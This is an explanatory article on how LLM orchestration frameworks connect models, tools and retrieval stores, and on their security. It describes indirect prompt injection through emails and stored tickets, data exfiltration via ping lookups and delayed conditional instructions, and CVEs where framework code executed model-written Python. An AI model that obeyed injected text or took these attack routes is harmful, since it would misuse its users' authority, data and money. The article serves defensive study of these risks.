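# Orchestration frameworks for LLM applications and the security of chained models, tools and retrieval stores

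## How orchestration frameworks connect models, tools and retrieval stores

An orchestration framework is a software library that builds prompts for a large language model (LLM), calls the model, runs the tool calls the model outputs, and passes the results from one step to the next. LangChain, LlamaIndex, Guidance and Semantic Kernel are well-known examples. All four date from 2022 and 2023, when developers began to put LLMs inside ordinary software. A company can use such a library to have a model answer questions from the company's manuals, look up information in its database or send email on its behalf.

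By itself, a model only takes in text and gives out text, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chatbot can refer back to an earlier message only because the program around it resends the whole conversation with each call. Much of that program is the same in every application. It fills in a prompt template, a text with blanks for the parts that change, such as the user's question. It calls the model, checks that the answer has the expected form, pulls out the useful fields, runs whatever tool comes next and stores the history.

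Frameworks supply this code, along with adapters for third-party products. LangChain lists more than 160 integrations for loading documents and more than 40 for vector databases. Its tutorial application, which answers questions about a web page, takes about 40 lines of Python. A common interface also makes it easier to change suppliers, and LangChain advertises that developers can switch models with minimal changes to their code.

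Templates in Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel Components* can contain function calls as well as blanks. The framework runs the functions first, inserts their output into the text, and sends the result to the model. A function can itself be a prompt. If template B calls template A, the framework renders A, sends it to the model, inserts the model's answer into B, and then sends B to the model. This second prompt contains the developer's instructions alongside text that the model generated from whatever A contained.

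### Who decides the next step

These applications differ mostly in how much they let the model decide. A chain is a sequence of model, tool and retrieval steps in an order fixed by the developer. In an agent, the model chooses the next tool and its arguments while the program runs. Current documentation often calls a chain a "workflow". LangChain's *Workflows and Agents* adopts the AI company Anthropic's distinction, in which workflows follow "predefined code paths", while in agents the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

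An agent runs in a loop, and the model's output determines each next step. The framework calls the model, runs any tool calls in its output, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the output contains no tool calls or the loop reaches a step limit, which LangChain sets at 9,999 unless the developer lowers it.

A graph falls between a chain and an agent. The developer defines nodes, which can be functions, model calls or whole agents, and the edges the program can follow between them. Where the path forks, either code or a model picks the edge. In one LangChain example, a program sorts questions about a product and sends each to a separate process for pricing, refunds or returns. A model may do the sorting, but it can only pick among branches the developer has written. Microsoft presents the range of designs as a scale from "model decides everything"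 to "code decides everything", and elsewhere advises developers not to use an agent where they could write an ordinary function.

### The main frameworks

Harrison Chase released LangChain as an open-source project in October 2022, while working at the machine-learning startup Robust Intelligence, and by April 2023 it had become a company. With the early library, developers joined composable steps (a template, a model and a parser) so that the output of each became the input of the next. Version 1.0, released on 22 October 2025, centred the library on a standard agent and moved much of the older code into a separate package. Version 1.4.6 followed on 14 October 2026.

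LangChain's agents run on LangGraph, the company's lower-level library for graphs. The nodes of a LangGraph program read from and write to a shared state, which for an agent includes the messages so far. A checkpointer can save a snapshot of the state after each step. The example in LangChain's *Checkpointers* runs two nodes in sequence and saves four snapshots: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Snapshots of the same conversation share a thread identifier, and a new message with that identifier continues from the saved state.

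A developer can also rerun the program from an earlier snapshot, which repeats every later model call and API request. A program that issues refunds would issue the same refund again unless the payment system recognised the duplicate. Saving state to a database converts live program objects into text or bytes, and loading it converts them back. During this second conversion, called deserialization, the contents of a store can affect the program that reads it.

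Jerry Liu started LlamaIndex in November 2022, under the name GPT Index, to give models access to a user's own documents. LlamaIndex's *Introduction to RAG* defines a document as a container for any data source, such as a PDF or the output of a database, and a node as a chunk of a document. An index arranges the nodes for searching. A retriever fetches the nodes relevant to a query, postprocessors filter or reorder them, and a response synthesizer gives the query and the remaining nodes to a model. If there are several retrievers, a router picks one or more by comparing the query with a description of each. Developers usually use these components through a query engine, which takes a question and returns an answer.

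Guidance, a Python library from Microsoft, works at a lower level than the other frameworks. A Guidance program interleaves fixed text, which the library inserts itself, with gaps for the model to fill. The developer can limit what goes in each gap with a list of options, a regular expression (a pattern such as "eight digits") or a context-free grammar (a set of rules that can describe a whole format like JSON or SQL).

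To see how it enforces the rule, it helps to know that a language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Guidance's engine works out which tokens could come next without breaking the rule for the current gap, and rules out the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of allowed tokens, the program draws the next token from

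p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), summed over all u in A, when t is in A; and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a gap can be filled only with "refund", "return" or "question", and the model would have put 60 per cent of its probability on a conversational opening. That 60 per cent is removed, and the probabilities of the tokens that can begin one of the three words are scaled up proportionally to total 100 per cent. The engine needs little processor time for this, about 50 microseconds per token with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to Moskal (2026) in *llguidance 1.7.0*.

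Microsoft says *Guidance* produces output whose structure is "100% guaranteed" and cuts delay and cost by 30 to 50 per cent. The guarantee covers only the output's form, and it doesn't establish whether restricting output makes an application harder to attack. The model's choice among the permitted outputs still depends on everything in the prompt. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, so Microsoft recommends it chiefly for open models that developers can host themselves.

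The technique has since spread beyond the library. Guidance 0.2.0, released on 7 January 2025, adopted a separate engine called llguidance. According to the release history in IBM's *llguidance-1.7.5 metadata and description*, the engine was merged into llama.cpp and SGLang, two programs for running models. Version 1.7.0 of the engine came out on 18 March 2026.

Microsoft launched Semantic Kernel in March 2023, according to the software vendor Atlan. Developers use a central object, the kernel, to register connectors to models and vector stores, as well as plugins (named groups of functions). The library supports both chains and agents, because a template can call a plugin's function at a fixed point, or the framework can describe the function to the model and let the model generate a call to it.

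Microsoft (2025) introduced Microsoft Agent Framework on 1 October 2025 as the successor to Semantic Kernel, merging it with AutoGen, a research library for making several agents work together. The new framework adds graphs with saved checkpoints, and Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026. Microsoft promised to support Semantic Kernel's first major version for at least a year after that release, until April 2027 at the earliest, and Atlan found developers still committing code to Semantic Kernel on 18 September 2026. It gets fixes and security patches but no new features, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*.

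Visual builders let developers connect the same parts on a canvas. In Langflow, an open-source builder that appeared in 2023, a developer places boxes for a prompt, a model, a vector store or a tool and draws lines between them. A server stores the drawing and runs it, including any Python the developer has typed into a box. Unlike LangChain, which is a library inside a developer's program, Langflow is a running service with its own network address.

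### Retrieval, step by step

A model's training data does not cover later events or a firm's private files, and a whole archive is too long to fit in a prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses both problems by fetching the relevant passages from a retrieval store, usually a vector database, and giving them to the model with the question.

LangChain's tutorial builds a retrieval store from a single blog post of 43,131 characters. The code loads the page, strips the HTML and splits the text into chunks of at most 1,000 characters. Neighboring chunks overlap by up to 200 characters, so a sentence near a cut may still appear whole in one of them. This produces 66 chunks. Full-length chunks with the full overlap would give 54, but the splitter cuts at line breaks and similar places where possible, so many chunks are shorter than the limit.

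An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text, in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The database stores the numbers beside the chunk itself and some metadata, such as the address of the page. When a question comes in, the same model embeds the question, and the database returns the chunks whose embeddings are nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

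cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The tutorial's search tool retrieves the two best matches. Chunks are ranked only by closeness of meaning, regardless of who wrote them.

What happens to the matches depends on the design. In the version that LangChain calls 2-step RAG, a chain, the program searches every time and calls the model once. In the agentic version the model decides whether to search and what to search for, which takes two model calls at least and brings the risk that it skips a search it needed. The agent can also search more than once. Given a question in two parts, the tutorial's agent looked up the standard method of task decomposition, read the result, and wrote a second query about extensions of that method. (The second search seems to have returned the same two chunks as the first,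 and the model answered from those.)

The two designs also put the passages in different places. The agent receives them as the result of a tool call. In the chain, LangChain's sample code adds them to the end of the system prompt, directly after an instruction to treat them as data only. The system prompt is the opening text in which a developer tells the model how to behave. A variant of the chain appends the passages to the user's message instead. The application can keep each passage's metadata in a separate field, but the model receives only what the code writes into the text.

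### A tool call, step by step

The framework handles search the same way as any other tool. LangChain's *Tools* defines a tool as a function paired with a schema that gives the function's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The framework sends the schemas to the model with the prompt.

To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and gives its arguments. An example in LangChain's *How to call tools using ToolNode* contains the name "get_weather", one argument (the location "sf") and an identifier. The model runs nothing itself, so the framework parses this output. Models sometimes write arguments that are not valid JSON, and LangChain has a special class for these failures so that the program can report the error instead of crashing. If the call parses, the framework runs the function with the model's arguments. It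 then converts the return value to a string (here, that it is 60 degrees and foggy), puts the string in a message with the same identifier, adds the message to the conversation and calls the model again.

A developer can prevent the model from setting an important argument by hiding it from the schema and having the application fill it in, for instance with the logged-in customer's account number. A developer can also make the program pause before running certain tools until a person has approved, edited or rejected the call. Microsoft suggests such approval for functions that carry out a task, as opposed to those that only retrieve information, although the framework runs both in the same way.

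In all these cases the developer has chosen the tools and usually written their descriptions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic published in November 2024, instead lets agents "dynamically discover and invoke external tools", in Microsoft's words. The application connects to an MCP server and receives a list of tool names, descriptions and input schemas, which it passes to the model like any others. One server can serve many applications, and a developer can add a tool without writing code for it. But the operator of the server writes the description that the model reads, and can change it later. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft states that developers use third-party servers at their own risk and recommends reviewing the data sent to and received from them.

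### A customer-support assistant

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its email. The agent has four tools: one searches a vector store of policies and resolved support tickets, one looks up an order in the shop's database, one issues a refund and one sends a reply. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, gives an order number and asks for a refund. The table shows the text that accumulates in the model's context, which is everything the model reads when it produces its next output.

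| Step | Text that joins the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The program starts | System prompt with the shop's rules; schemas of the four tools | The shop's developer, or a server's operator if a tool comes through MCP |
| 2. The email arrives | Sender, subject and body | The customer, or anyone else who knows the address |
| 3. The model asks for a search | A query about refunds for items damaged in delivery | The model, working from the email |
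| 4. The store returns two passages | The returns policy; an old ticket about a broken teapot | The shop's staff; the earlier customer whose message the ticket contains |
| 5. The model asks for the order | The order number | The model, copying from the email |
| 6. The database returns a record | Item, price, date, address, delivery note | The shop's software; the customer, who typed the address and the note |
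| 7. The model asks for a refund | The order number and an amount | The model |
| 8. The payment service responds | A confirmation | The payment company |
| 9. The model asks to send a reply | The text of an email to the customer | The model |

When the model generates the refund call, its context contains six blocks of text, the first written by the developer. A chain could do the same work while giving the model less discretion. The code would always search and look up the order, then let the model choose only between issuing a refund and passing the case to a colleague. The model would still read the email, the old ticket and the delivery note before choosing.

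Those three are untrusted data, content that someone other than the operator could have written or altered. Security engineers call the place where such data enters a program a source, and the operation where it can do harm a sink. Here the inbox is a source and the refund tool is a sink. Between them the data crosses a trust boundary, a point where it passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one and where the program should check it. If the shop gave its assistant a fifth tool that runs Python, the worst outcome would be remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs commands of their choice on the shop's server.

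A flaw in a framework's own code can receive a CVE number, which publicly identifies a known vulnerability, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. When the flaw is in how a model responds to text, there may be no line of code to fix, so researchers tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its stated goal.

Programmers solved an older version of this problem in databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input into an SQL command, any SQL in the input can change what the command does. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never executes the input as a command. Riley Goodside showed that a user's input could make GPT-3 ignore its instructions. In September 2022, the programmer Simon Willison named this attack "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, in the blog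 post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

The remedy does not work for a language model, because the model has no second channel. Before each call, the system prompt, the email, the old ticket and the order record become a single sequence of tokens. Markers show where each message begins and ends, and training teaches models to give the system prompt more weight, but this is a learned tendency that a model can depart from even without an attacker. For example, the blog post in LangChain's tutorial describes a program that had to respond in JSON, and LangChain warns that if a question retrieves that chunk, the model may answer in JSON too. LangChain recommends precautions but writes that "no mitigation is foolproof", since instructions and data share the same context window.

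Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) that an attacker could exploit this by placing instructions in content that an application fetches for itself, such as a web page. They got Microsoft's Bing Chat and their own test applications to follow such instructions. They called the attack indirect prompt injection, since the attacker doesn't have to prompt the model directly. In the shop's case, a sentence in the teapot ticket would be enough. It could stay in the retrieval store for months, and it would enter the token sequence, beside the developer's rules, whenever another customer wrote about something broken.

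## What the architecture alone implies about untrusted data

Some conclusions about the shop's assistant follow from how its parts are connected, whichever model it uses. To draw them, an analyst must first state what the attacker can do and which parts of the system are trusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and elsewhere, assumes an attacker who can alter web pages, documents or tool outputs that an agent will read, but who has no access to the model's internals. The paper treats the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The trusted parts are the host system, a security policy and a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action before it happens. A well-behaved model is still desirable, but an analyst working from these assumptions can't count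 it as protection and has to examine where data can flow.

### Integrity labels

An integrity label records whether an outsider could have influenced a piece of data. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine labels with an operation called the join, written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

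If a step reads the inputs x₁ to xₙ, its output y gets the label

L(y) = L(x₁) ⊔ L(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ)

so an output is no more trusted than its least trusted input. In a finer version, each label lists everyone who could have written the data, and the join is the union of the lists.

A programmer can often work out which inputs affect which outputs in ordinary code, but nobody can yet do this precisely for a language model. Costa and colleagues therefore apply the rule to the whole context, giving the model's output the join of the labels of every message and tool description in its prompt. An untrusted label means that the structure of the program can't rule out an outsider's influence on the output, which may still be correct and harmless.

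*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) calls the influence of untrusted text explicit when fragments of the text reappear in the model's output, and implicit when the text controls the model's decision without appearing there. For example, the influence is explicit when the model copies an order number from an email into a tool call. It is implicit if a sentence in the email leads the model to issue a refund but doesn't appear in the refund call. A filter that looks for copied text would miss this implicit influence.

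The table applies the rule to the nine steps of the kettle conversation.

| Step | Text that joins the context | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt and tool schemas | Trusted | The developer wrote them |
| 2 | Customer's email | Untrusted | A stranger wrote it |
| 3 | Search query | Untrusted | The model wrote it after reading the email |
| 4 | Returns policy and old ticket | Untrusted | A stranger wrote the ticket, and an untrusted query selected both |
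| 5 | Order lookup | Untrusted | The model copied the number from the email |
| 6 | Order record | Untrusted | An untrusted number selected it, and the customer typed the delivery note |
| 7 | Refund call | Untrusted | The model wrote it from a context containing steps 2 to 6 |
| 8 | Payment confirmation | Untrusted | It is the result of an untrusted call |
| 9 | Reply to the customer | Untrusted | The model wrote it from the same context |

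The model produces its first output at step 3, after the email has arrived, so none of this assistant's outputs are trusted. The returns policy is labelled untrusted even though the shop's own staff wrote it, because Costa and colleagues label a tool's result according to the call and its arguments as well as the data the tool reads. The arguments matter because someone who can influence the search query can affect which true statements the model sees.

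The context can't become trusted again either, because each step adds text and removes none. Having another model summarise the email first doesn't help, because, as *SPA* (2026) points out, the summary of a low-integrity email is itself low-integrity. A new conversation starts clean unless something carries over from the old one. In the shop, the email carries over, because the software files it in the retrieval store as a resolved ticket when the case closes. If the software doesn't save the integrity label too, the same text will come back as trusted in a later conversation. *RTBAS* (2025) warns that side effects of this kind can bypass an information-flow policy.

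Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trusted. If the shop connects a third-party MCP server whose operator can rewrite its tool descriptions, the context is already untrusted at step 1.

### Why one context forces a bad choice

Labels affect what the assistant can do once the program enforces them. One policy from Costa and colleagues allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. In the shop, that policy would block every refund and reply, including those to honest customers. Removing the policy would let the assistant do its job but would also remove the guarantee.

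When a program tracks labels through model calls, the context's label "can quickly become too restrictive", according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). *Trident* (2026) explains why this affects agents more than ordinary programs. In an ordinary program, a branch that depends on untrusted data eventually ends, and the code after it doesn't have to inherit the label. An agent decides what to do next after every observation, so the branch never ends and later steps keep inheriting the label.

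*RTBAS* asks a person to approve the blocked calls, but that person may tire of deciding. Costa and colleagues describe a more permissive labelling method that identifies which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those messages alone. A refund could then no longer depend on an irrelevant ticket about a teapot, but it would still depend on the email requesting it.

A better defense is to keep untrusted text out of the context in which a model chooses actions. Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The program stores untrusted results in variables and gives the planner only the variable names.

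Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks the system to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls the email tool and receives a variable name. It passes that name to the quarantined model with a request for a summary, receives a second variable name, and passes that to the messaging tool. The people who wrote the emails can affect the message's content but can't add a step or change the recipient.

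The shop's planner needs slightly more information, because its next step depends on whether the customer wants a refund, wants to return something or has a question. The program can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "refund", "return" or "question", as Guidance does with a list of options. Such an answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. Costa and colleagues include this maximum in the label, so that a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text but reject a paragraph from the same text.

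*Trident* keeps a running total of the bits in the answers and in any signals that an attacker can trigger, such as failed queries. If the answers total β bits and the signals total σ bits, the attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) observable sequences of actions, with the trusted inputs and randomness held fixed. Three yes-or-no answers and no such signals would allow at most eight sequences. The bound limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose from, but not how harmful they are. One of the eight might be a refund for an undamaged kettle, so ordinary code still has to check that the order belongs to the sender, that the money goes back to the original card and that the refund doesn't exceed the price.

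Splitting the context suits tasks whose steps a planner can choose without seeing the data. *Trident* describes a task where the plan has to depend on the data. A manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and some requests, and the user asks the agent to take care of them. The user or the company can still set some limits beforehand, such as allowing one payment, below a cap, to a vendor already on file. With "Do what Jane's email says" there are no such limits, and *Trident* concedes that no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's.

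The split also fails if free text passes back to the planner. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which the component that reads untrusted data passes a conditional instruction into the main context, such as one to take some action when the user next says thanks. The instruction takes effect in a later model call.

### How far the confused deputy fits

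A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

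Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, with no way to keep them apart. The engineers added a system call that let a program state which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and grant the right to use it. The user would hand over a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write to whatever file that capability identified. A user with no right to the billing file could not have supplied a capability for it.

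The shop's assistant resembles the compiler because it can issue refunds that the person who wrote the email can't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) classifies prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent uses a human's authority to act on untrusted content.

The compiler, however, treated the file name it received as data and did what its code specified, but under the wrong authority. In an agent, injected text can change the task itself. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the compiler's problem as uncertainty about whom the deputy serves and the agent's as uncertainty about what that person intended.

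This weakens Hardy's remedy. Capabilities would have worked for the compiler because its code could reliably use the user's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics. A model that holds several capabilities may use any of them in response to instructions in an email. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Capabilities can still help if ordinary code narrows them before the model runs. If the code gives the model only the right to refund one of the sender's orders, a confused model still can't refund anyone else's.

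David C also relays a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While handling the kettle email, then, the assistant could do only what that customer could do. Once it retrieved the teapot ticket, a strict reading would apply the join rule to its authority too. It could then do only what both customers may do, which might be no more than reading the public returns policy.

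A personal assistant shows another limit of the comparison. The user and the agent may both be permitted to delete a file, but the deletion is an attack if the instruction came from a web page. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) use such a case in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* to argue that identical actions can be legitimate or not depending on who gave the instruction and what the user wanted. A permission check alone would allow both the legitimate deletion and the attack. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where content came from, and require the program to consult both before each tool call. The second graph is harder to maintain because, as noted earlier, nobody can trace precisely which part of a context produced a model's decision.

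### Two rules of thumb

Few developers track labels, but a simpler test appeared in 2025. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In a system with all three, an attacker can use the untrusted content to tell the model to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack.

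The shop's assistant has all three, and removing one is harder than it looks. Even if the code allows replies only to the person who wrote in, that person may be the attacker, and a reply can still give them another customer's address. To prevent this, the shop would have to restrict the order lookup to the sender's own orders. External communication is also hard to recognise, since an agent can leak data by loading an image. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case in which the coding agent Claude Code required approval for many network commands but not for "ping". An injected instruction could use the name lookup that ping triggers to send out secrets.

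The trifecta covers only data theft, not sabotage, as Willison acknowledged in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). If an email causes the assistant to refund two hundred unrelated orders, the shop loses money but no private data. Removing the assistant's access to customer records and its ability to send email would not prevent this, because the attack needs only an inbox and a refund tool.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It takes its form from Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which tells browser programmers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Under Meta's version, an agent may have at most two of these properties within a session:

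- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires human approval or another reliable check. The rule covers the two hundred refunds, because a payment system is sensitive and a refund changes state. It also permits some changes within a session, such as browsing the web and then opening internal systems, provided the program has disabled communication by then. This agrees with the label analysis, because the context stays untrusted but the agent can no longer send data out.

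The weak point is the combination of A and C. Meta's example is a research assistant that runs in a sandbox without the user's login data and can fill in forms on arbitrary websites. An injected page could make it vandalise a public wiki. Willison later added a note to the November post, preserved in a Hacker News thread, objecting that this pair "can still produce harmful results" without access to private systems. Meta says that the rule targets the most severe consequences and doesn't cover spam or false statements in an agent's answers.

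The rule also leaves a gap because it applies only within a session. Suppose the shop runs two agents. One files incoming mail in the retrieval store and can't reach orders or payments, so it has A and C. The other issues refunds using only the shop's own store, which the developer trusts, so it has B and C. Each agent complies with the rule, but a stranger's text can still reach the refund tool through the store. The developer could prevent this by treating the store as untrusted, but the rule leaves that judgement to the developer. Labels saved with each ticket would have made that judgement unnecessary.

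### The arithmetic of chaining

Labels show which influences are possible but give them no probabilities. A common argument supplies some. If each of n model calls obeys an injected instruction with probability p, and the calls are independent, the probability that at least one obeys is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2% and n = 50, this is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. To keep the total at 5% over 50 calls, the chance of obeying on each call would have to be about 0.1%.

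The same reasoning can make a chain look safer. If an attack succeeds only when k models in a row pass it on, each with probability q, it succeeds with probability qᵏ. With three models at 50% each, that is 12.5%.

Both results assume that calls fail independently. This is implausible for copies of one model reading the same email, because wording that works on one copy will probably work on the others. Brodt and colleagues also cite adversarial text that works across several different models, so using models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence.

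| How the calls' failures are related | At least one of 50 obeys (2% each) | All three relay the attack (50% each) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 12.5% |
| All fail together or none does | 2% | 50% |
| Unknown | Between 2% and 100% | Between 0% and 50% |

Positive correlation therefore pushes the two figures in opposite directions. Suppose that half of all attack texts fool a given model 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. The average is still 50%, but a randomly chosen text fools all three copies with probability (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or 36.5%, nearly three times the 12.5% expected if the copies failed independently. An attacker with access to the same model can also try many texts in private and send one that works, which makes the average over all texts irrelevant.

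### Whether chaining adds risk

The case that larger LLM applications are more dangerous has five premises:

1. Each data source that a developer connects lets more people put text into a prompt.
2. A model may follow instructions in any text in its prompt.
3. One step's output becomes another step's input, so an attacker's influence can spread.
4. Each tool adds to what that influence can do.
5. No check between the steps reliably removes it.

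If all five hold, the number of routes from outsiders to harmful actions is the number of untrusted sources times the number of consequential tools, because any source can influence any tool in a single-context agent. The shop's assistant has three untrusted sources (the email, the old ticket and the delivery note) and two consequential tools (refund and reply), which makes six routes. Adding a tool that runs Python would make nine, and then adding web search as a fourth source would make twelve.

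The first and fourth premises have little to do with chaining, since one model call with the same sources and tools would have the same routes. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. On the second premise, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences built into the model, though the argument only requires that they sometimes can.

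The third and fifth premises concern chaining, and a developer can make them false. Suppose one model reads the email and may output only "refund", "return" or "question". Ordinary code checks the sender and looks up the order. A second model drafts the reply from the shop's policy without seeing the email, and code calculates any refund. This chain makes two model calls where a single prompt might have made one, but the email can affect the refund only through a choice of three words and an order number that the code has checked. Separate steps add little protection if each model passes a free-text summary to the next.

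*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses attack–defence trees, which can show both effects at once. An OR node joins alternative ways of reaching a goal, and a sequential AND node joins steps that must succeed in order. Connecting more sources adds alternatives, while narrow steps add conditions that an attacker must meet. Long routes are still dangerous if there are enough of them. Five independent routes, each with the three relays from the earlier calculation, would give the attacker a 49% chance of succeeding on at least one.

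These percentages rest on assumed rates of 2% and 50%, and the architecture alone can't supply observed ones. Nagaraja and Bahsi base their exploitability scores for a medical assistant on known vulnerabilities where possible and on stated assumptions elsewhere. The scores let them compare attack routes but not predict how often anyone will break in. A diagram also can't show how many honest customers would lose a refund under a strict policy, or what approving each refund by hand would cost.

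The architecture also can't show what attackers will choose to do. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and divided attacks into seven stages, from the first injection to the final harm. In their abstract they count at least 21 attacks that passed through four or more stages, but in their introduction they count fifteen. Either count shows that people have built multi-step attacks, but a collection of prominent cases leaves out failed attempts and systems that nobody tried to attack.

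## Case reports of frameworks acting on model output

A diagram can show that an email might influence a refund, but not whether the email could make a particular framework run code. Security researchers test this one program at a time. They find a line where framework code acts on a model's output without checking it, build a small application around it and try to make an attack work. A report of a working attack proves that a path exists in certain versions under certain conditions. Such reports don't show how common these paths are, because researchers choose which code to look at and seldom publish the searches that found nothing.

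### Model-written Python in LangChain

The earliest well-known cases come from LangChain in 2023. Its LLMMathChain answered math questions written in plain language, such as what the sum of the first six Fibonacci numbers is. It used a prompt template to have the model turn the question into Python, then ran the code and returned the result.

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes a simple attack on the chain. The company's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, entered code instead of a sum and told the model to repeat it exactly. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did so, and the chain passed the code to an unrestricted interpreter. The demonstration only displayed the contents of a file, but almost any Python would have run. The chain's design relied on the template to keep the model to mathematics and treated the resulting code as trustworthy, even though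 anyone who could type a question could write that code.

An outside developer reported the problem in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA requested a CVE number at the end of March because LangChain had not yet fixed it. MITRE (2023), the non-profit that runs the CVE list, recorded it as CVE-2023-29374, which covers LangChain up to version 0.0.131 and has a severity score of 9.8. NVIDIA found that its own exploit no longer worked as of version 0.0.141.

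PALChain, which also ran programs written by a model, had the same weakness. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36258* (2023) lists every version before 0.0.247 as vulnerable to code execution, again with a score of 9.8. Version 0.0.247 is more than a hundred version numbers after the repair to LLMMathChain.

NVIDIA found two related flaws, one in a chain that fetched web addresses chosen by the model and one in a chain that ran model-written SQL. LangChain removed the affected chains from its core library, which made developers less likely to use one unknowingly but didn't make the technique safe. A chain built to run whatever Python a model writes has no obviously wrong input to reject, so the developer can only limit what the interpreter can access.

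### A hotel search that ran code

Nobody designed Semantic Kernel's search function to run model-written code, which makes Microsoft's report of 7 May 2026 on its own framework more instructive. The researchers built an agent that finds hotels. They loaded hotel records into the framework's in-memory vector store, which keeps its data in the running program instead of a separate database, and gave the model a search tool with one argument, the city. A search then went as follows:

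1. The user asks for hotels in Paris.
2. The model outputs a call to the search tool with the city set to "Paris".
3. The framework writes a filter as a line of Python text: `lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`. A lambda is a small unnamed function, and x stands for one hotel record.
4. Python's `eval()` turns the text into a working function, and the framework uses it to pick out the Paris hotels.
5. The framework ranks those hotels by the similarity of their embeddings to the query.

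The flaw, CVE-2026-26030, begins at step 3, where the framework copied the model's argument unchanged between the quotation marks. Even an ordinary search for the city of L'Aquila would have failed, because Python would have read the apostrophe as the end of the name and the remaining letters as broken code. An attacker can put valid code after the closing quotation mark instead, and `eval()` then runs it, so the attack is a form of SQL injection that uses Python instead of SQL. The framework could have avoided the flaw by keeping the city in a variable and comparing each record with it, which doesn't require `eval()`.

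The attacker still has to get the model to write the argument. In the demonstration, the prompt told the model to call the search tool with the attacker's text as the city, and the model did. That single prompt opened the Windows calculator, a standard harmless way to show that an attacker can start any program. Against a real service, the command would run on the server that hosts the agent.

Microsoft illustrated the attack with a locally run model and reported neither a success rate nor a comparison between models. Its report therefore shows what the framework would do with a hostile argument, but not how often a given model would produce one.

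To exploit the flaw, an attacker must be able to influence the agent's input by prompt injection, and the agent must have the search plugin backed by the in-memory store in its default configuration. The flaw affects versions of the Python package before 1.39.4. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030*, the fixed version came out on 10 February 2026, nine days before the public record. That record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), advises developers not to use the in-memory store in production. Microsoft doesn't estimate how many agents met both conditions.

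The same code was dangerous even without a model. Microsoft's *GitHub* (2026), a vulnerability database entry named after the site that issued the CVE number, describes an application that lets users submit filter text directly, so an attacker would not need to manipulate a model. The entry contradicts itself on whether the attacker must be logged in, which in practice would depend on the application.

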